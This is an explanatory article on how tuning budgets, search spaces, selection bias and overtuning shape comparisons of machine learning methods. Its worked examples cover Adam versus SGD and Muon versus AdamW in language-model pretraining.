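# How tuning protocols and compute budgets decide which machine learning method appears to win

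## What it means to compare two training methods

In machine learning, a training method is a procedure that fits a model, such as a neural network, to data. The term covers algorithms that adjust a model's numerical weights, formulas for the error they reduce, and whole recipes that combine a model design with a way of training it. A paper that introduces a new method usually contains a table in which the method scores higher than older ones on a shared test problem, and other researchers rely on these tables to decide what to build on. The scores depend both on the methods and on how much effort the authors put into adjusting each one before measuring it. When later researchers repeated the comparisons with equal effort for every method, the order often changed.

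### The basic terms

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labeled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare how well logistic regression and a convolutional neural network (CNN) predict the label. Logistic regression is a simple linear model that works from word counts, while the CNN slides small learned filters along the sequence of words. Logistic regression is the *baseline* here, the established method against which researchers compare a newer one. A *workload* is a test problem made up of a model, a dataset and a task.

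Before the CNN can train, someone has to choose its learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), its number of filters and a few other settings. These settings, which training does not learn, are *hyperparameters*, and one complete choice of their values is a *configuration*. The *search space* is the set or distribution of configurations from which tuning may choose. For the CNN, Dodge and colleagues allowed between 64 and 512 filters and a learning rate between one millionth and one tenth. They drew 50 configurations at random from this space (random search) and trained a model with each. Those 50 trials were the *tuning budget*. The separate *compute budget* is the computation that a single training run may use, counted in steps, tokens, operations or time. Each CNN run could make at most 50 passes over the training data.

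Researchers choose among the 50 trained models by scoring them on a *validation set*, which is data kept out of training for this purpose. They use a separate *test set* only to measure the final choice. *Model selection* is the rule that picks the configuration and checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) whose score is reported. The *tuning protocol* consists of the search space, the search method, the budget and the score used to choose. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices, so the same configuration run with two seeds gives somewhat different scores.

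The best CNN reached 40.5 percent accuracy on the validation set and the best logistic regression 39.8 percent. But with fewer than about ten trials each, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy. This is a *ranking reversal*, a change of winner when only the comparison protocol changes.

### Defaults, a fixed budget, or unlimited tuning

"Which method is better?" can mean at least three things. Someone who will train only once, without tuning, needs to know which method is better at its default settings. A team that can do twenty runs needs to know which is better after twenty runs of tuning. A theorist, or a company that would do any number of runs to gain a fraction of a point, would naturally want to know which is better when both are tuned without limit.

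These readings can produce different winners, as in this hypothetical example. A configuration drawn at random from method A's search space scores 80 with probability 0.5 and 70 otherwise. One drawn from method B's scores 85 with probability 0.1 and 60 otherwise. B wins 85 to 80 with unlimited tuning, but A wins on average, 75 to 62.5, when each method gets a single random draw.

A comparison at default settings is harder to interpret, because defaults are rarely chosen at random. If B's inventors searched until they found the configuration that scores 85 and made it the default, B wins from the first run. The comparison therefore includes whatever tuning the inventors did beforehand, and the default may suit their workloads better than the user's.

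Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, describe the same contrast as a difference in the shape of two valleys of error. One method has a deep but narrow valley that a search easily misses, while another has a shallower, wider one that almost any search will find. Comparing only the lowest points of the two valleys in effect assumes an infinite tuning budget. They studied optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, where the long dispute over Adam and stochastic gradient descent was largely about tuning.

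### The expected best score

For the reading in between, a fixed budget, there is a formula. Let F(x) be the probability that one randomly drawn configuration scores x or less. The best of n scores is x or less only if all n of them are, and because the draws are independent this has probability F(x)^n. The expected best score is then

E[max] = ∫ x d(F(x)^n)

which is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by the probability that it turns out to be the highest of the n. For A and B the integral shrinks to a line each. A ends at 70 only if all n trials give 70, so its expected best is 80 − 10 × 0.5^n. For B it is 85 − 25 × 0.9^n.

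| Trials for each method | Expected best of A | Expected best of B | Leader and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.00 | 62.50 | A by 12.50 |
| 5 | 79.69 | 70.24 | A by 9.45 |
| 10 | 79.99 | 76.28 | A by 3.71 |
| 15 | 80.00 | 79.85 | A by 0.15 |
| 16 | 80.00 | 80.37 | B by 0.37 |
| 20 | 80.00 | 81.96 | B by 1.96 |
| 50 | 80.00 | 84.87 | B by 4.87 |

When both methods get the same number of trials, B overtakes A at the sixteenth. Suppose now that B's inventors give B twenty trials and run A, the baseline, once. They can expect scores of 82 for B and 75 for A, and will report a gain of 7 points, 5 of which come from the nineteen trials that A did not get. Giving B ten trials and A one is worse because it reverses the ranking. B appears to win by 1.3 points, but it would lose by 3.7 if A also got ten trials.

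A comparison with unequal budgets is still informative if the method with the smaller budget wins. The expected best score never falls as trials are added, so, as Dodge and colleagues point out, that method would still win if it had as many trials as its rival. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Even a win with the smaller budget may not hold at larger budgets. In the table, A with one trial beats B with five, which shows that A wins when both have five trials but not that it wins when both have sixteen.

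They proposed that researchers report the expected best validation score as a curve over budgets, from one trial up to the number they ran. This takes no extra training, because one random search yields a list of validation scores, and the share of scores at or below x estimates F(x) in the formula. Earlier work estimated the same quantity by resampling such a list many times, which adds error that the direct calculation avoids.

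When Dodge and colleagues drew these curves for published comparisons, the curves crossed repeatedly. An earlier paper had found that ELMo, a pretrained language model that supplies word representations, works better frozen than adjusted during training. Dodge and colleagues reproduced this for budgets between roughly six hours and one day. With ten days the adjusted version won, and below two hours plain word vectors beat both. Among four models for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a simple word-overlap baseline needed 2 trials to match its published accuracy in expectation, while the model that the original paper proposed needed 20. A well-known question-answering model needed 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, to reach its published score. The paper that reported that score did not describe any search.

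Such reconstruction was necessary because papers left the information out. The group sampled fifty papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10 percent gave the number of trials and 8 percent the bounds of the search. Readers who don't know how many configurations were tried cannot place the best one's score on any curve.

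### How far such a curve can be trusted

A single search is only one sample of the results a method could produce. With twenty trials each, B still misses its good configuration in 12 percent of searches, and an experimenter who runs one of those searches will see A win by 20 points. The statistical debate over the curve has mostly been about this variation between searches.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that Dodge and colleagues' estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial, because it draws from the observed scores with replacement and so can miss the top score. With 25 observed scores and a budget of 25, the best score gets only about 64 percent of the weight. In a simulation built from real document classification results, the averaged estimate was higher for the worse of two networks at budgets of 20 to 25 trials. Tang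 and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative that draws without replacement.

In reply, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the bias but measured how much each estimate varies from one search to the next. They ran 100 trials each for a CNN and a simpler model, treated the model that won on all 100 as the true winner, and then drew small searches of 15 to 30 trials from these results. The unbiased estimate picked the wrong winner more often than the biased ones, because it depends only on the single highest score when the budget equals the number of trials. This test is more relevant than bias for comparing methods, as opposed to forecasting one method's score, but it used only one pair of models.

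Neither estimate shows whether there are enough data to trust it. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of document classifiers. In one sample the more complex network overtook the simpler one after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimate, but in the other it never did. They propose a confidence band that contains the entire true curve with a stated probability for any distribution of scores, provided that the trials are independent. Bounding the first k trials of a curve at 80 percent confidence takes about 6.25 × k trials, so a claim about 20 trials needs about 125. The bands can also support a published ranking. After 48 trials each for the language model DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3, the two bands did not overlap over a substantial range, which Lourie and colleagues count as strong evidence for the newer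 model.

They also prefer the median to the mean, and this choice can decide which of the imaginary methods wins. By the seventh trial, B is more likely than not to have found its 85, so from then on it wins most searches and has the higher median best score. A has the higher mean until the sixteenth trial, because B loses by 20 points when it loses and wins by only 5. A researcher who can run only one search and cares about a bad outcome should look at the mean or, better, the whole distribution.

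A more awkward problem is that F depends on the search space as much as on the method. If B's inventors narrow its space until half of the configurations score 85, B overtakes A at the second trial instead of the sixteenth, with no change to the algorithm. Teja S and colleagues therefore define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, and hold that its designers should supply both. This makes the comparison well defined. It also rewards designers who know their method well, which is arguably fair, since users benefit from that knowledge too. But the usual ranges for older methods draw on more years of experience, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple correction could account for that.

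A comparison also depends on whether the budget is counted in trials or in time. On the sentiment task, one CNN run took 39 seconds on a graphics card, and one logistic regression run took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. The curves cross near ten trials, but logistic regression could try about 250 configurations in the time ten CNN runs take. Software may also enforce the same time limit differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that tunes models automatically, found that two systems treated the time budget as a hard stop, while a third checked it only between rounds of its loop and could overrun. It recommends reporting the time actually used alongside the nominal budget.

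The largest body of evidence on how many tuning trials a stable ranking takes comes from Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They tuned ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded data, with about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. On continuous-control tasks, such as robotics, most of the gain in score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms kept shifting after that, so a flat score curve is poor evidence that the ranking has settled. On the Atari games, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials while the scores kept rising. The choice of configuration affected scores more than the seed did in 92 percent of the pairs, though the two effects were about equal among the best quarter of configurations.

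Unlimited tuning can't be observed in a finite search. Dodge and colleagues declined to extend their curve beyond the trials they had run. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) does extend it, by assuming that scores near the best configuration follow a simple mathematical form. With 48 trials, confidence bands that didn't use this assumption became uninformative after 8 trials, while bands that used it stayed informative past 48. The extension is only as reliable as the assumed form, but it makes claims about well-tuned methods refutable by further trials.

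### Selection bias and overtuning

A configuration's validation score is a noisy measure of its true quality because the validation set is finite. If twenty equally good configurations are each measured with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points above the true value on average. This is *selection bias*, which arises because choosing the highest score favours configurations whose noise happened to be positive. The average excess is about 1.2 points with five configurations and 2.5 with a hundred, but zero for a method with only one trial. Unequal tuning therefore favours the better-tuned method both by finding configurations that really are better and by giving it more chances at a lucky score.

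The sentiment task has 1,101 validation sentences, so a score of 40 percent accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Noise of this size is common, and here it is larger than the 0.7-point gap between the best CNN and the best logistic regression.

Selection bias changes what a reported score measures. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies searches over prompts for language models and distinguishes the winning prompt's score on the examples that helped to choose it from the score to expect on fresh examples if one reruns the whole search with the same budget and uses the prompt it returns. Only the second describes what a user of the method will get. In the paper's experiments, reports based on the first score were sometimes too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

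Inflated scores can still rank methods correctly, however. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned on the test set, which textbooks warn against, to measure the effect. They trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language benchmarks, with eight architectures per benchmark. For each architecture, they ran 30 searches of 30 random configurations each, and from each search they selected the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. Selecting on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small paraphrase-detection task. The ranking of the architectures stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures with nearly equal scores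 swapped places.

Tuning on the test set inflates scores less than the idealised calculation suggests because real configurations are not equally good. On CIFAR-10, the same configuration scored best on both the validation and test sets in nearly half of the searches, so tuning on the test set gained nothing in those cases. The ranking holds because every architecture got the same number of trials and was tuned on the same set, but it can change when only some methods are tuned on the test set. On MRPC, with both language models tuned on validation data, RoBERTa scored 85.96 and DeBERTaV3 scored 86.23. RoBERTa scored 87.13 when tuned on the test set, so a paper that tuned only RoBERTa that way would have ranked it above DeBERTaV3. The study covers random search with small budgets, and search methods that learn from earlier scores could inflate the results more.

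A clean test set removes the inflation from the winner's reported score, but the search may still have dropped a good configuration for one that looks better on validation data and is worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this effect *overtuning* and measures it by tracking the search's favourite, the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the test error of the current favourite minus the lowest test error of any favourite up to that point. Relative overtuning divides this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any favourite achieved over the first or default configuration. If the default has a test error of 20 percent, an earlier favourite had 16 and the final one has 17, relative overtuning is 0.25, meaning the search has lost a quarter of its gain. If the final one has 21,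 relative overtuning is 1.25, and it would have been better not to tune.

Schneider and colleagues computed this measure for the stored results of seven large tuning studies. About 60 percent of searches showed no overtuning, and 70 percent lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10 percent, the final configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried. These shares exclude the 38.5 percent of searches in which no favourite improved the test score by more than 0.001, because the ratio becomes unstable there. The results also varied widely between studies. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15 percent ended below their starting point.

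A closer analysis covered 14,400 searches, each with 500 configurations, on datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off, and more data made it less likely. Overtuning affected flexible models more than a simple linear one. The most dependable remedy was to make the validation score less noisy with repeated cross-validation, which splits the data into training and validation parts many times and averages the scores. Five rounds of five splits reduced both the frequency and the size of the losses. This requires training 25 models per configuration instead of the one needed for a single split, so under a fixed compute budget, choosing more reliably means trying fewer configurations.

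## Adam against stochastic gradient descent, 2017 to 2021

An optimizer works from the gradient, which gives how fast the error on a batch of training examples rises as each weight increases. The older standard optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually with an addition called momentum. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam as an alternative and wrote that its hyperparameters "typically require little tuning". Between 2017 and 2021, several groups compared the two and reached seemingly incompatible conclusions. Most of the disagreement comes from which hyperparameters each group tuned and how widely it searched.

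### The update rules

Let θ be the weights, g_t the gradient at step t and η the learning rate. SGD moves each weight against its gradient:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η g_t

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum in which older gradients fade by a factor γ, often 0.9, at every step:

d_t = γ d_{t−1} + g_t

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η d_t

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

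m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

Both averages start at zero and are too low at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t. With m̂_t and v̂_t for the corrected averages and α for Adam's learning rate, the step is

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Adam's usual settings are 0.9 for β₁, 0.999 for β₂ and 10⁻⁸ for ε (epsilon), which originally served only to prevent division by zero.

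The division by √v̂_t makes Adam an *adaptive* method. If two weights have steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about α, because it divides each gradient by its typical size. AdaGrad and RMSProp, two earlier adaptive methods, do something similar.

### The case against adaptive methods

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, argued that this equalizing can hurt a model on new data. They constructed a classification problem in which the only useful feature equals the label, 1 or −1. Two other features always equal 1, and each of the rest occurs in a single training example. The adaptive methods end up giving every feature a weight of the same size. A new example's score is then proportional to its label plus 2, which is either 3 or 1, so the model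 classifies every new example as positive. SGD puts more weight on the useful feature and makes no errors, as long as more than a quarter of the training examples are positive.

They then trained networks on four real tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and two kinds of sentence parsing. For each optimizer they tried at least five initial learning rates, and added more whenever the best one was at the edge of the grid. They also tuned how the learning rate decays during training. They left all other settings, including epsilon, at their defaults, because a full grid would have taken too much computation and the initial learning rate and its decay had mattered most.

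SGD had the best result on all four tasks. On CIFAR-10 its test error was 7.65 percent, against 9.60 percent for RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods. The margin was much smaller on one of the parsing tasks, where SGD's best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. Adam reached that score after 6 passes over the data, while SGD needed 18 to match it. Wilson and colleagues also disputed Adam's reputation for needing little tuning, since adjusting its learning rate and decay gave better results than the defaults on every task. They suggested that practitioners reconsider using adaptive methods.

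### Adam as a generalization of momentum

Two years later, Choi, Shallue and colleagues pointed out in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) that both the theory and the experiments had left out epsilon. If epsilon is 1,000, Adam's denominators for the two weights in the earlier example, with gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, are 1,000.1 and 1,000.001. These are practically equal, so the first weight moves a hundred times as far as the second, as it does under SGD. The steps also become tiny, so the learning rate has to rise along with epsilon.

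The general derivation is short. Set β₁ = γ and β₂ = 0, so that √v̂_t is just the absolute value |g_t|. Let the learning rate be

α_t = ε η (1 − γ^t) / (1 − γ)

The factor 1 − γ^t cancels Adam's correction of m_t, and the step becomes

[η / (1 − γ)] × m_t / (|g_t|/ε + 1)

As epsilon grows, the denominator |g_t|/ε + 1 approaches 1. The average m_t equals (1 − γ) d_t, because m_t and d_t weight past gradients by the same powers of γ. The step therefore approaches η d_t, which is exactly the momentum step. (In their appendix, Choi and colleagues leave the factor 1/(1 − γ) out of the stated learning rate, but it appears in the next line of their derivation.)

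They call this relationship *inclusion*. One optimizer includes another if, for any hyperparameters of the second, some sequence of settings for the first brings its updates arbitrarily close to the second's. Momentum includes SGD, since γ = 0 gives SGD exactly, and Adam includes both. NAdam, a variant of Adam, includes Nesterov's version of momentum. So a perfectly tuned Adam cannot do worse than perfectly tuned momentum on whatever measure the tuning optimizes.

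This conclusion depends on what counts as an optimizer. Choi and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule plus the hyperparameters the user can change. By that definition, Adam with epsilon fixed at 10⁻⁸ is a more restricted optimizer that does not include momentum as a special case. The 2017 ranking applies to this restricted version, so it can be correct without contradicting the inclusion argument.

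### Reproducing the ranking and removing it

An argument about perfect tuning matters little unless ordinary searches can find the right settings. To test whether they can, Choi and colleagues ran searches on seven workloads, with a budget of 10, 50 or 100 successful trials depending on the workload. They usually started with a wide search space and used the results to choose a narrower one.

"On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning" (Choi et al., 2019) used Wilson and colleagues' code and grid of learning rates to reproduce their CIFAR-10 result, in which RMSProp and Adam had higher test error than plain SGD and SGD with momentum. When it also tuned momentum's γ and the epsilon of RMSProp and Adam, using 24 preliminary and 16 final trials for each optimizer, all four reached nearly identical test error.

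The final search for Adam covered epsilon values from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. At such values Adam behaves almost exactly like momentum, so this tie is evidence that Adam can approximate momentum in practice, but not that adaptive steps work well for classifying photographs. However, in Choi and colleagues' own training setup, which used a different form of learning rate decay, tuning the learning rate and its decay was enough to equalize the optimizers with epsilon at its default.

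They did the same with two results from DeepOBS, a benchmark suite for optimizers. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam did worse than momentum on a CIFAR-100 network, and plain SGD was slightly ahead on *War and Peace*. When they tuned all the hyperparameters, Adam beat momentum, which beat SGD, on both tasks.

The best epsilon values spanned ten orders of magnitude across the four workloads of the main comparison. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, NAdam with an epsilon of 9,475 trained a standard network to 77.1 percent accuracy. The best published result with comparable image processing was 76.5 percent, which another team reached using momentum. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one on CIFAR-10 because the two teams tuned separately.

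Some differences between optimizers remained after careful tuning. A Transformer, the type of network used in current language models, reached the target error with Adam in 60 percent of the steps it needed with momentum. Adam also matched SGD's final result in a quarter of the steps. In this comparison, the final search for Adam's epsilon ran only from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. Since momentum was also tuned, and Adam could at worst have behaved like it, the adaptive steps probably helped. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the choice of optimizer made almost no difference.

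### What the larger search costs

The inclusion argument holds only as tuning grows without bound, and it does not establish how many trials are enough. The search spaces in Choi and colleagues' appendix allow a rough estimate for the CIFAR-10 comparison. Adam's initial search space covered 20 orders of magnitude for epsilon, which momentum users don't have to tune, and 6 for the ratio of learning rate to epsilon. The final space covered 4 and 2. A random draw from the initial space, on a logarithmic scale, therefore lands in the final one with probability 4/20 × 2/6, or 1 in 15. Ten draws all miss it about half of the time, and fifty draws all miss it about 3 percent of the time.

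Choi and colleagues note that fewer than 20 trials were often enough in the final search spaces. That count excludes the preliminary trials and the years of experience behind the initial guesses, which they concede are hard to quantify. Overtuning can also make an optimizer perform worse on the test set than another optimizer, even one it includes as a special case.

To measure how much tuning optimizers need, Teja S and colleagues computed the expected best score at each tuning budget for several versions of Adam and SGD on nine tasks. They fitted one distribution per hyperparameter to configurations that had done well across the tasks, and used the same distributions for every task.

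Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every budget. The SGD variants averaged about 20 percent below it after a few trials and about 10 percent below it at large budgets. Adam with all four hyperparameters tuned started lower and climbed to within 2 or 3 percent. By the inclusion argument, it must eventually catch up because it can use the default values, but on average it had not done so at the largest budgets tested. Similarly, SGD gave better average results on the classification tasks when momentum and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) were fixed at standard values than when they were tuned, up to a budget of 16 trials.

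These results contradict the 2017 claim that SGD is as easy to tune as Adam, but only on average. On CIFAR-10, a version of SGD with a decaying learning rate beat every version of Adam, even on a summary score that favors early success. The design has two weaknesses. First, most of the comparison tasks had already been used to fit the distributions, and the budgets exclude the computation used for that fitting. Second, the distribution for epsilon stopped at 1, and the learning rate was drawn independently of it. Adam can imitate momentum only if epsilon and the learning rate are raised together, which such a search will seldom do, so it barely tests the optimizer that Choi and colleagues had in mind.

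### Fifteen optimizers

By 2021 the literature contained more than a hundred optimizers, most of them tested only by their inventors. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) independently compared fifteen popular ones. They used eight problems from DeepOBS, budgets of 1 (the default settings), 25, 50 and 75 tuning runs, and four schedules for changing the learning rate during training, totaling 53,760 runs. They tuned with one seed, then repeated the best configuration with ten.

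No optimizer performed best on all eight problems. Fifty tuning runs improved on the default settings by a median of about 3.4 percent. Seventy-five runs with a schedule that warms up the learning rate, holds it and then lowers it gave a median improvement of about 5.2 percent. The effect varied widely across optimizers and problems.

The most practical finding was that running several optimizers at their defaults and keeping the best did about as well as spending the same computation on tuning one of them. An optimizer's defaults already reflect its inventors' tuning, so trying fifteen optimizers this way is itself a small search over good candidates. Adam and its relatives tended to have good defaults, but those of SGD and momentum were poor on several problems, so a new method is likely to beat untuned SGD.

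Nesterov's version of momentum often beat Adam on image classification in this benchmark. Schmidt and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate, β₁ and β₂ but left epsilon fixed, so this result may not contradict Choi and colleagues, whose results favored the adaptive methods. Schmidt and colleagues say that Adam with a tuned epsilon would count as a different optimizer. Their problems included no Transformers and nothing as large as ImageNet, which limits what the benchmark can show about language models. It also predates Muon, a rival to Adam for training them.

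### Who should choose the search space

These results conflict because researchers disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Schmidt and colleagues took hyperparameter ranges from each optimizer's inventors where they could. Otherwise they gave similar distributions to hyperparameters with similar names, because a user without better information would do the same.

Choi and colleagues objected to shared search spaces because hyperparameters with the same name can be different quantities. If the error function is multiplied by ten, every gradient grows tenfold. SGD then takes steps ten times as long, but Adam's steps barely change because it divides by a running estimate of gradient size, which cancels the factor. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore means different things for the two optimizers. Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own search space and adjusted it for each workload,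 as an expert would.

Teja S and colleagues reply that adjusting the search space by hand for each dataset assumes knowledge that a person with a new problem does not have. They count the search distribution as part of the optimizer and require it to be the same for all tasks. Schmidt and colleagues are sympathetic. They consider it a flaw for a method to need tuning but come without a usable search space, and they think a benchmark should expose that flaw.

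| Study | Epsilon in Adam | Source of the search space | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Default | Grids set by hand for each task | SGD ahead on all four tasks |
| Choi and colleagues | Tuned, up to 10¹⁰ | Preliminary trials for each optimizer and workload | Adam never behind momentum |
| Teja S and colleagues | Default, or drawn from 10⁻⁸ to 1 | One fitted distribution for all tasks | Adam with only its learning rate tuned is the safest choice |
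| Schmidt and colleagues | Fixed | Inventors' advice, otherwise similar ranges | No overall winner |

Adjusting the search space to the workload is suited to measuring what an expert can achieve, while sampling from a fixed distribution is suited to measuring how well an automatic search will do on an unfamiliar problem. When the optimizers' hyperparameters have different units, a shared search space is the hardest of the three choices to defend, because it can put an optimizer at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to either measurement.

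*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) later re-tested the CIFAR-10 comparison, mapping the difference between SGD with momentum and Adam over a range of learning rates and epsilon values. The learning rate explained almost all of the variation and epsilon almost none. But each comparison gave both optimizers the same learning rate, and epsilon went no higher than 10⁻⁴. Choi and colleagues' final search on the same task had started ten orders of magnitude above that, so the re-test could not have detected the effect they reported.

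Running more seeds does not settle such disputes. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) reproduced both of the conflicting conclusions about CIFAR-10 by changing only Adam's search space. The confidence intervals did not reflect this dependence because they measure variation between runs, and every run in a comparison shares the same search space.

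Cooper and colleagues propose accepting a conclusion only if many small random searches agree on it. They ran 200 trials of each optimizer, repeatedly drew small samples from the results, and recorded which conclusion each sample supported. About 79 percent of the samples supported the conclusion that SGD does not beat Adam, which meets a 75 percent threshold for agreement but not an 80 percent one. They also proved that a stricter version of the rule cannot yield contradictory conclusions within a given computing budget. The proof assumes that the probability of any configuration differs by at most a fixed factor between permitted search distributions. The original dispute violates this assumption because one side fixed epsilon at 10⁻⁸ and the other searched values above 10⁶.

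### Batch size

None of the four studies in the table varied the batch size, the number of examples used to compute each gradient, to see how it affected the ranking. Choi and colleagues listed this as their first caveat, and later work has shown that batch size can change how Adam and SGD compare. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained language models with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of text, using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. Adam did about equally well at all three sizes. SGD with momentum matched it at 64 and fell further behind as the batch grew. With a batch of 16, SGD beat Adam on a model with a billion parameters.

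*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to images, genomes and graphs. In every setting the advantage shifted from SGD toward Adam as the batch grew, but the crossover came at much larger batches for images than for text. This helps explain why SGD did so well in the early image experiments while Adam became standard for language models. It also means that the 60 percent figure for the Transformer is specific to the batch size of 256 at which Choi and colleagues measured it.

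Even SGD's wins at small batch sizes depend on how many of Adam's hyperparameters were tuned. Both of these studies mainly tuned the learning rate and momentum, a narrower search than the inclusion argument requires. When Zhang and colleagues tuned β₁ and β₂ separately instead of keeping them equal, Adam came closer to SGD at the smallest batch sizes.

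## Muon against AdamW in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict each *token* (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text from the tokens before it, and its *loss* measures how poorly it predicts them. AdamW, a variant of Adam, has been the standard optimizer for this stage for years. Muon, which appeared in 2024, has become its main rival. Estimates of Muon's advantage range from almost nothing to a factor of two, and much of that range comes from differences in how research groups tuned the two optimizers and chose settings for models too large to tune.

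### How the two optimizers update a matrix

AdamW is Adam with a separate term for weight decay. With η for the learning rate, λ for the strength of the decay, and Adam's averages m̂ and v̂ as before, the update of a weight matrix W is

W_t = (1 − ηλ) W_{t−1} − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Like Adam, it treats each entry of the matrix separately.

Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average M of the gradient matrix, much as momentum does. Every matrix has a factorization M = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V contain directions and Σ contains the *singular values*, the factors by which M stretches its inputs along those directions. Muon drops Σ, so that every direction counts equally. Apart from a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, the update is

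W_t = (1 − ηλ) W_{t−1} − η UVᵀ

Suppose the gradient of a 2×2 weight matrix stays constant, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The gradient's singular values are 1.9, for what the two inputs share, and 0.1, for the difference between them. AdamW changes all four weights by the same amount, which changes only the matrix's response to what the inputs share. Muon's step has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so it changes the response to the shared part and to the difference equally.

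An exact factorization is slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration. Muon first rescales M, and each round then replaces every singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. In the example, the two singular values start at a ratio of 19 to 1, and five rounds bring them to about 0.70 and 0.79. Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers, and AdamW updates the rest of the model, including the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers.

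### What a twofold speedup means

An optimizer with a "2× speedup" over AdamW reaches the same loss with half the tokens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) estimates speedup by fitting a curve to AdamW's final loss at several token counts and reading off how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4×.

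This ratio magnifies small differences in loss. Loss falls very slowly with compute, roughly as compute to the power −0.05 (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*). A 2 percent difference in loss therefore corresponds to a difference of about 40 percent (2/0.05) in estimated compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate for AdamW can look like a large gain for the competing optimizer.

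Early estimates of how much Muon saves over AdamW varied widely. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reported that Muon needed 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, with hyperparameters carried over from AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reported that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens.

### Eleven optimizers, tuned separately

Wen and colleagues listed eight optimizers whose inventors had claimed a 2× speedup over AdamW, and suspected that the AdamW baselines were weak. Several of the papers introducing these optimizers had copied AdamW's settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3, including its peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

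They then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which an earlier study had found to be the best use of a fixed compute budget. They searched by coordinate descent, starting from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper. They varied one hyperparameter over a grid while holding the others fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this for all the hyperparameters until no change helped. In one search for AdamW, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Coordinate descent can miss improvements that require two changes at once, such as the joint increase in epsilon and learning rate that Choi and colleagues used to make Adam imitate momentum.

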